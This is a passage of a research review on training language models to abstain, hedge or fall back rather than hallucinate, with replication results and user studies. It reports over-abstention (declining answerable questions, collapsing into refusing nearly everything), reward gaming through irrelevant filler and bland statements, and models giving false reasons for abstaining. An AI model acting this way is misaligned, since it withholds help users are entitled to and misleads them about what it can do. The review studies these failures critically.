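The simplest test is to make a model answer the questions it declined. Suppose two models each decline 40 of 100 questions, and each gets 50 right when made to answer all of them. Model C gets 45 of the 60 questions it attempted right, but only 5 of the 40 it declined. Model D gets 30 of its 60 and 20 of its 40. Model D is right half the time on both groups, so its choice of which questions to decline is no better than random.

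In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) measure this with a single score, the Refusal Index. It is the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting it wrong, so Model D would score zero. A single reply doesn't reveal these probabilities, so they estimate the correlation from the four counts in the test: right or wrong, attempted or declined.

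Changing how cautious the prompt is affects the index much less than it affects accuracy. Prompting five models to be more or less cautious changed the proportion of right answers by a normalized 0.80 on average, and the index by 0.18 in absolute value. Across 16 models, the best predictor of a high index was model family, not size.

A high score on the forced-answer test still wouldn't rule out the cue hypothesis. A model that declined every question about an obscure person would do well, because it would get most of those questions wrong if forced to answer. The test therefore needs pairs of questions about the same subject, one that the model can answer correctly and one that it can't. Cheang and colleagues' associated errors could supply the second question in each pair. Rewording or translating both questions would show whether the model's decision to answer or decline depends on the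 phrasing.

Steering could then test whether abstention training relies on the doubt signal. Researchers would suppress the signal in a trained model and repeat the questions it had correctly declined. The model should start guessing if training had connected the signal to the decision to decline, but keep declining if it had learned cues from the wording. Researchers would also need to measure whether the model becomes worse at choosing which questions to decline, not just count abstentions, because steering can make a model more or less cautious about everything, as it did in the circuit experiments.

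## Do these methods make models more reliable without making their answers worse?

A model trained to avoid false statements can become less useful even if it knows as much as before. There are five common ways for this to happen, and each needs its own measure:

| What gets worse | Example | Measure that detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Over-abstention | The model declines a question it could answer | Accuracy on declined questions when the model must answer |
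| Fewer correct details | A biography shrinks from nine true facts to four | Supported claims per answer |
| Blandness | Visa advice says only that rules vary by country | How often a judge prefers the new answer to the old one (win rate) |
| Irrelevant filler | A biography of a gardener explains what gardeners do | Share of claims that are both supported and relevant |
| Weaker instruction following | The user asks for three sentences and gets ten | IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check |

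The usual measures of hallucination miss most of these losses. Precision is the share of an answer's claims that evidence supports, so bland statements and irrelevant truths raise it. The main score in *AbstentionBench* is the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines. This score doesn't drop when the model also declines answerable questions, so the benchmark also reports how many of the abstentions were justified.

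Checking one measure of answer quality isn't enough, because training can raise one score and lower another. When Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the continuous VeriScore reward, its score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, rose from 87.2 to 88.7, but its AlpacaEval score fell by 12.5 points. The model had learned to write general statements that were hard to get wrong.

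### Repeating five experiments

The people who designed these methods produced most of the evidence on whether they make answers worse. Amatya and colleagues (October 2026) independently repeated the experiments behind five of the methods and did not fully reproduce any of the published results.

- **FLAME** fine-tunes a model on its own answers to factual requests and on human answers to other requests. It then applies DPO, ranking the answers to factual requests by precision.
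- **FactAlign** labels whole answers and single sentences as desirable or undesirable, and trains on those labels.
- **KnowRL** uses GRPO with a reward for the final answer and for facts in the reasoning.
- **FactGRPO** is Amatya and colleagues' name for the method in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which rewards precision, detail and relevance.
- **FAITH** estimates whether the model knows an answer, writes that estimate into the prompt, and rewards replies that fit it.

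The researchers first tried to follow each method's original setup. F1@100 in the table combines precision with the number of supported claims, up to a target of 100.

| Method | Measure | Published | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Biography precision, compared with standard training | +5.6 points | +2.6 points |
| FLAME | Win rate against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, retrained | F1@100, compared with its baseline | +24.8 points | −2.6 points |
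| KnowRL, released model | SimpleQA accuracy on attempted questions | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
| FactGRPO | Biography precision | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FAITH, without its retrieval stage | Average gain in precision | +1.2 points | +0.3 points |

When Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce FLAME's results, it made biographies more accurate, but by less than half the published margin. The judge preferred the standard model's replies much more often, which contradicts the original claim that FLAME made replies no less helpful. They had to use substitutes for FLAME's reward models, which its developers hadn't released, and for the original judge, which was no longer available. These substitutions may explain part of the gap.

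The released FactAlign model did better than the retrained one. It made 12.0 unsupported claims per answer, compared with 14.7 for its starting model, and slightly more supported claims. The retraining used a smaller model and left out a set of general preference data. The original paper also reported a small loss without that data, so the gain seems to depend on it.

KnowRL's released model scored higher on SimpleQA than its starting model despite getting fewer questions right, because the score excludes declined questions. On 500 questions, the starting model declined 51 and got 9 of the other 449 right (2.0%). The released model declined 465 and got 2 of the other 35 right (5.7%).

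The same counts show that wrong answers fell from 440 to 33, a benefit the score doesn't measure. The model avoided about 58 errors for each right answer it lost. Most users would welcome that trade on questions this hard, but it isn't evidence that the model knows more.

The caution comes from KnowRL's reward, which gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering therefore scores higher on average than declining only when the model has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. Retraining with the learning rate in the released code, ten times the one in the paper, made the model refuse nearly everything. With the paper's settings and initial fine-tuning stage, the refusal rate in training stayed near 0.2%.

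### Comparing the methods on one model

Amatya and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and gave every version the same tests. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions. The last column combines precision and the number of supported claims after removing irrelevant claims. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the other reported figures.

| Training | SimpleQA: right / wrong / declined | TruthfulQA: right | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: precision | Biographies: F1, relevant claims only |
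|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 / 15.4 / 81.2 | 41.6% | 12.0 | 35.1% | 32.5 |
| FLAME | 3.2 / 11.7 / 85.1 | 42.4% | 10.6 | 33.8% | 32.4 |
| FactAlign | 3.2 / 15.5 / 81.3 | 43.5% | 11.7 | 34.3% | 32.6 |
| KnowRL | 3.2 / 14.6 / 82.2 | 40.3% | 11.3 | 28.1% | 29.1 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2 / 53.4 / 41.4 | 23.1% | 10.1 | 34.2% | 34.2 |
| FAITH | 4.9 / 95.1 / 0 | 17.0% | 0.4 | 37.4% | 3.6 |

No method clearly improved on the untrained model. Only two gains were statistically significant. One was FactGRPO's rise of 1.7 points in the last column, which stopped being significant when the target number of claims went from 20 to 23. The other was FAITH's gain in precision after the relevance filter, which came from answers that contained almost nothing. Fine-tuning on FAITH's short answers cut the average biography from 274 words to three.

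FactGRPO gave a few more right answers on SimpleQA, but more than three times as many wrong ones. The model behaved almost identically after the initial fine-tuning alone, so the reinforcement learning wasn't responsible. The same is true of its worse result on TruthfulQA. In general, the second stage of training changed very little, with no clear difference between using reinforcement learning and using a fixed set of preferences.

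FLAME's small change on SimpleQA may be more useful than it looks. It removed 37 errors per 1,000 questions and lost two right answers.

### True statements that don't answer the question

Amatya and colleagues found filler, meaning supported but irrelevant claims, in about two-fifths of the long biographies. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a FactGRPO model replied that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider the climate and soil. This reply received 0.93 on the precision part of the reward.

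That model was trained without the relevance reward, but including it would have made little difference because it adds at most 0.1. A biography that stayed on the subject and got 12 of its 27 claims right would receive 12/28 + 0.1, or 0.53, so the model gets a far higher reward by changing the subject.

It is less clear that FactGRPO's training made filler more common. About 36% of its biographies contained filler, at the bottom of the range for the methods that wrote long answers. On Alpaca-Fact, a set of general factual requests, removing irrelevant claims lowered FactGRPO's precision by 15 points and the untrained model's by 13. Filler can raise the reward, but the training was short and may have ended before the model learned to add much more of it.

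### How much the scores depend on the checker

Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand without seeing the automatic labels. They agreed on whether the web supported a claim in 78% of cases. Where they agreed, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" labels. Many of the "unsupported" claims therefore did have support, so true precision is probably higher than the table shows.

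The relevance filter also removed too many claims. The researchers agreed with 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one, so the filler problem is probably smaller than the scores suggest.

Changing the evidence used to check answers had a larger effect than any training method. When the checker used the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search, the untrained model's precision on biographies fell from 35.1% to 14.0%. A short encyclopedia article leaves out many true details, and the checker counts each of them as unsupported. The same change moved FactGRPO from slightly below the untrained model to significantly above it.

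Replacing GPT-4o with an open-weight judge changed up to a third of the labels for short answers on TruthfulQA, although FactGRPO and FAITH still did much worse than the rest. Even with the same tools, two runs extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of the answers. A gain of one or two points in such a test could easily be noise.

### Limits of the repeat experiments

The failure to find gains is weaker evidence than it appears. In the shared comparison, Amatya and colleagues trained adapters (small sets of added weights) and left the original weights unchanged. They ran FactGRPO for 400 steps, about a tenth of the published amount, and say their result applies to that training budget rather than to the method. FAITH's reinforcement learning used about 11% of its training questions. Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once, so they couldn't measure how much results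 vary between runs.

FLAME was also at a disadvantage in the shared comparison because Llama-3.1-8B learned from answers that a different model, Llama-2-70B, had generated for the earlier experiment. FLAME's central idea is to train a model on its own answers, so that training doesn't teach it to state facts it hasn't already learned.

The study also left out TruthRL, RLCR and Binary RAR, three of the methods with the strongest published results, though other groups have tested each of them. Wang and colleagues confirmed that RLCR improves calibration, but by less than in its best original results. Luo and colleagues found that Binary RAR helped Llama but hardly changed Qwen3-8B.

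For TruthRL, the best independent evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who retrained it for their comparison with TAPS. They separated better answers from better abstentions. If a model attempts a share $c$ of the questions, the error rate among its attempts is

$$r=\frac{r_0}{c}-G_{\text{ans}}-\frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

Here $r_0$ is the starting model's error rate when it answers everything. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the number of wrong answers that training corrected, minus the number of right answers it made wrong, divided by the number of attempts. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of declined questions that the starting model would have got wrong.

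Suppose the starting model gets 40% of questions wrong, and the new one attempts half of them without giving better answers. If the new model declines at random, the starting model got 40% of the declined questions wrong, so $G_{\text{dis}}$ is 0.4 and the error rate among the new model's attempts is 0.8 − 0.4, still 40%. If the starting model got 70% of the declined questions wrong, the error rate falls to 0.8 − 0.7, or 10%.

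For TruthRL, $G_{\text{ans}}$ was positive in all nine combinations of model and dataset and averaged 5.07%, so the training did not make answers to short factual questions worse.

### What should a model say when it can't answer?

A bare "I don't know" doesn't tell the user what to do next. If the question lacks a necessary detail, the model can say what is missing. *Abstain-R1* gives the example of a problem that defines $x$ and then asks for $x^2+y$. A useful reply would point out that $y$ is undefined.

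The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 4,600 worked examples, then trained it with GRPO on a mix of intact and damaged maths problems. On a damaged problem, the model earns 0.3 points for answering "I don't know" and another 0.7 if a small verifier finds that its explanation matches a reference. On an intact problem, it earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and loses 1 for "I don't know". Correct formatting adds a point in every case.

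The table shows the results on the study's own test, which covers several subjects as well as mathematics:

| Training | Answerable: right | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined with the right explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Fine-tuning only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Full training without damaged problems | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
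| Full training without the reward for explanations | 55.9% | 17.2% | 64.5% | 50.2% |
| Full training, no penalty for declining intact problems | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Full training | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

When the fully trained model declined an unanswerable question, it gave the right reason about 81% of the time. Most of this skill came from the worked examples, since adding the reward for explanations raised that rate by only five points.

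The model trained to abstain got 57.2% of answerable questions right, about ten points below the 67.5% for the version trained without unanswerable problems, and it declined a fifth of the questions that had answers. The paper concludes that abstention didn't make the model worse on answerable questions because accuracy on them rose from 48.8% to 57.2%.

Like Song and colleagues' reward, this reward trains a model to spot faulty questions, not to admit gaps in its own knowledge. If the problem has no fault, a wrong guess earns one point more than "I don't know".

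A model's explanation for abstaining can also be wrong. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) retested models on questions where they had chosen "Unknown", this time without that option. The models answered about 66% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Yet in at least 94.6% of cases, their explanation for abstaining was that the question had no answer. A user who believed this would give up on a question that the model could often have answered.

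When a model can take actions as well as write, a good alternative to answering may be an action. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, call any safe alternative to finishing the task a "fallback". The model might restore a database to its earlier state, hand the job to another model or tell the user that it is stuck. It earns 1 point for success, $c$ for a fallback and 0 for an error.

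Ordinary reinforcement learning with this reward often led to a model that always fell back, the same kind of collapse that Che and colleagues describe. Arora and colleagues instead maximize

$$(1-c)\log p_S+c\log(1-p_E)$$

where $p_S$ is the probability of success and $p_E$ the probability of an error. If the model stops attempting a task, $p_S$ approaches zero and the first term falls without limit, so training keeps pushing it to try.

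Under this formula, a model with a fixed chance $p$ of success on each attempt does best to attempt the task every time when $p$ is at least $c$, and otherwise with probability $(1-c)/(1-p)$. If $c$ is 0.8 and $p$ is 0.2, for example, it should try a quarter of the time, whereas under the ordinary reward it should never try. The occasional attempts give the model a chance to improve, but some of them will be guesses on hopeless tasks.

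Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with five instructions, ranging from "always attempt an answer" to "avoid guessing". On AIME, a hard school competition, the most cautious instruction cut the share of problems answered incorrectly from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the share solved fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The model must have declined to answer at least 73% of the problems. The share solved fell so little because the model had been getting most of these problems wrong.

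In Minesweeper, caution improved performance. Revealing a mine counts as an error, clearing the board as a success, and surviving without clearing it as a fallback. With no reward for surviving, the model won 67.4% of games and hit a mine in 17.0%. With a reward of $c = 0.5$ for surviving, it won 77.4% and hit a mine in 6.0%. Arora and colleagues suggest that safer moves left the model in positions that were easier to win from. They haven't tested the method on coding agents or other long tasks, where a fallback such as undoing a change would matter most.

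### How people rate refusals and doubt

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions each, with replies that were correct, false or refusals. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with refusals. False answers satisfied them more than refusals did, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

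Some of the refusals explained that the system couldn't find enough information or that the information conflicted. When two of the 18 replies were refusals, adding an explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. When four were refusals, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which wasn't statistically significant. Four in 18 is 22%, slightly less than the 24% of CRAG questions that TruthRL's Llama model declined with documents available, so even a well-trained model may decline often enough to annoy people.

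Refusals also didn't make people trust the system's other answers more. Participants rated those answers no more accurate than answers from a system that never refused. However, the participants hadn't chosen the questions and lost nothing by accepting a false answer. Someone who had acted on bad medical advice might rate a refusal differently.

Hedging can make people less likely to accept a wrong answer. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) showed 210 people messages from an AI that was placing puzzle pieces. They accepted 78.3% of the wrong moves when the message was generic and 36.4% when it was hedged. They also became better at telling right moves from wrong ones, so the hedges did more than lower their trust in every move.

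The wording of a hedge also matters. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" made people's own answers more accurate. People were also less confident in the model's answer and less willing to act on it, but they judged the model just as honest and competent as before. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on these ratings.

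Together, these studies suggest that user satisfaction is a poor reward for training honest models. A model trained on the ratings from Nahar and colleagues' experiment would learn to make up an answer when it didn't have one.

### How automated judges rate doubt

Automated judges can penalize hedged answers more than people do. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gave judges a question, the correct answer and a reply to grade. Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct replies when they were unhedged, but only 47.8% after the researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure". Human judges graded replies by whether they were correct.

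The larger Llama-3-70B dropped much less, from 94.8% to 91.8%. These judges are now old, and newer ones may do better. But *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) still lists a preference for confident wrong answers among the known biases of automated judges. It says that grading instructions that reward appropriate hedging only partly correct this bias.

Because of this bias, a drop in a model's win rate after training may mean that its answers have become less useful or that the judge is marking down honest expressions of doubt. Comparing plain and hedged versions of the same answers would show how much of the drop comes from the hedges.

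### The costs that each study measured

The table lists the main drawbacks measured for the methods in this and earlier sections. A win rate of 50% means that the judge had no preference.

| Study | Cost measured | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues (TruthRL, no documents) | Right answers | Untrained model | Llama 32.1% → 31.0%; Qwen 22.7% → 18.6% |
| Jha and colleagues (+0.3 for abstaining) | Right answers | Untrained Qwen | 65% → 48% |
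| Mohamadi and colleagues (λ = 10, maths) | Right answers | λ = 0 | 88.5% → 62.9% |
| Damani and colleagues (RLCR, HotpotQA) | Right answers | Binary reward | 63.0% → 62.1% |
| Song and colleagues (10% damaged problems) | Right answers on hard maths | No damaged problems | Qwen2.5-7B 55% → 47% |
| *Abstain-R1* | Answerable questions declined | Untrained model | 18.8% → 20.4% |
| Arora and colleagues (most cautious setting, AIME) | Problems solved | No reward for fallback | Down 3.1 points |
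| Chen, Asai and colleagues (Binary RAR, Qwen3-8B) | Correct claims per biography | Untrained model | 8.8 → 8.6 |
| | General quality (AlpacaEval) | Untrained model | 54.7 → 53.9 |
| | Instruction following (IFEval) | Untrained model | 87.2 → 85.2 |
| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (FactGRPO, main version) | Supported claims per answer | Untrained model | 23.5 → 29.0 |
| | Win rate | Untrained model | 54.4% |
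| Amatya and colleagues (FLAME) | Win rate | Standard training | 37.7% |
| Amatya and colleagues (FactGRPO, Alpaca-Fact) | Precision lost when irrelevant claims are removed | Untrained model | 13 → 15 points |
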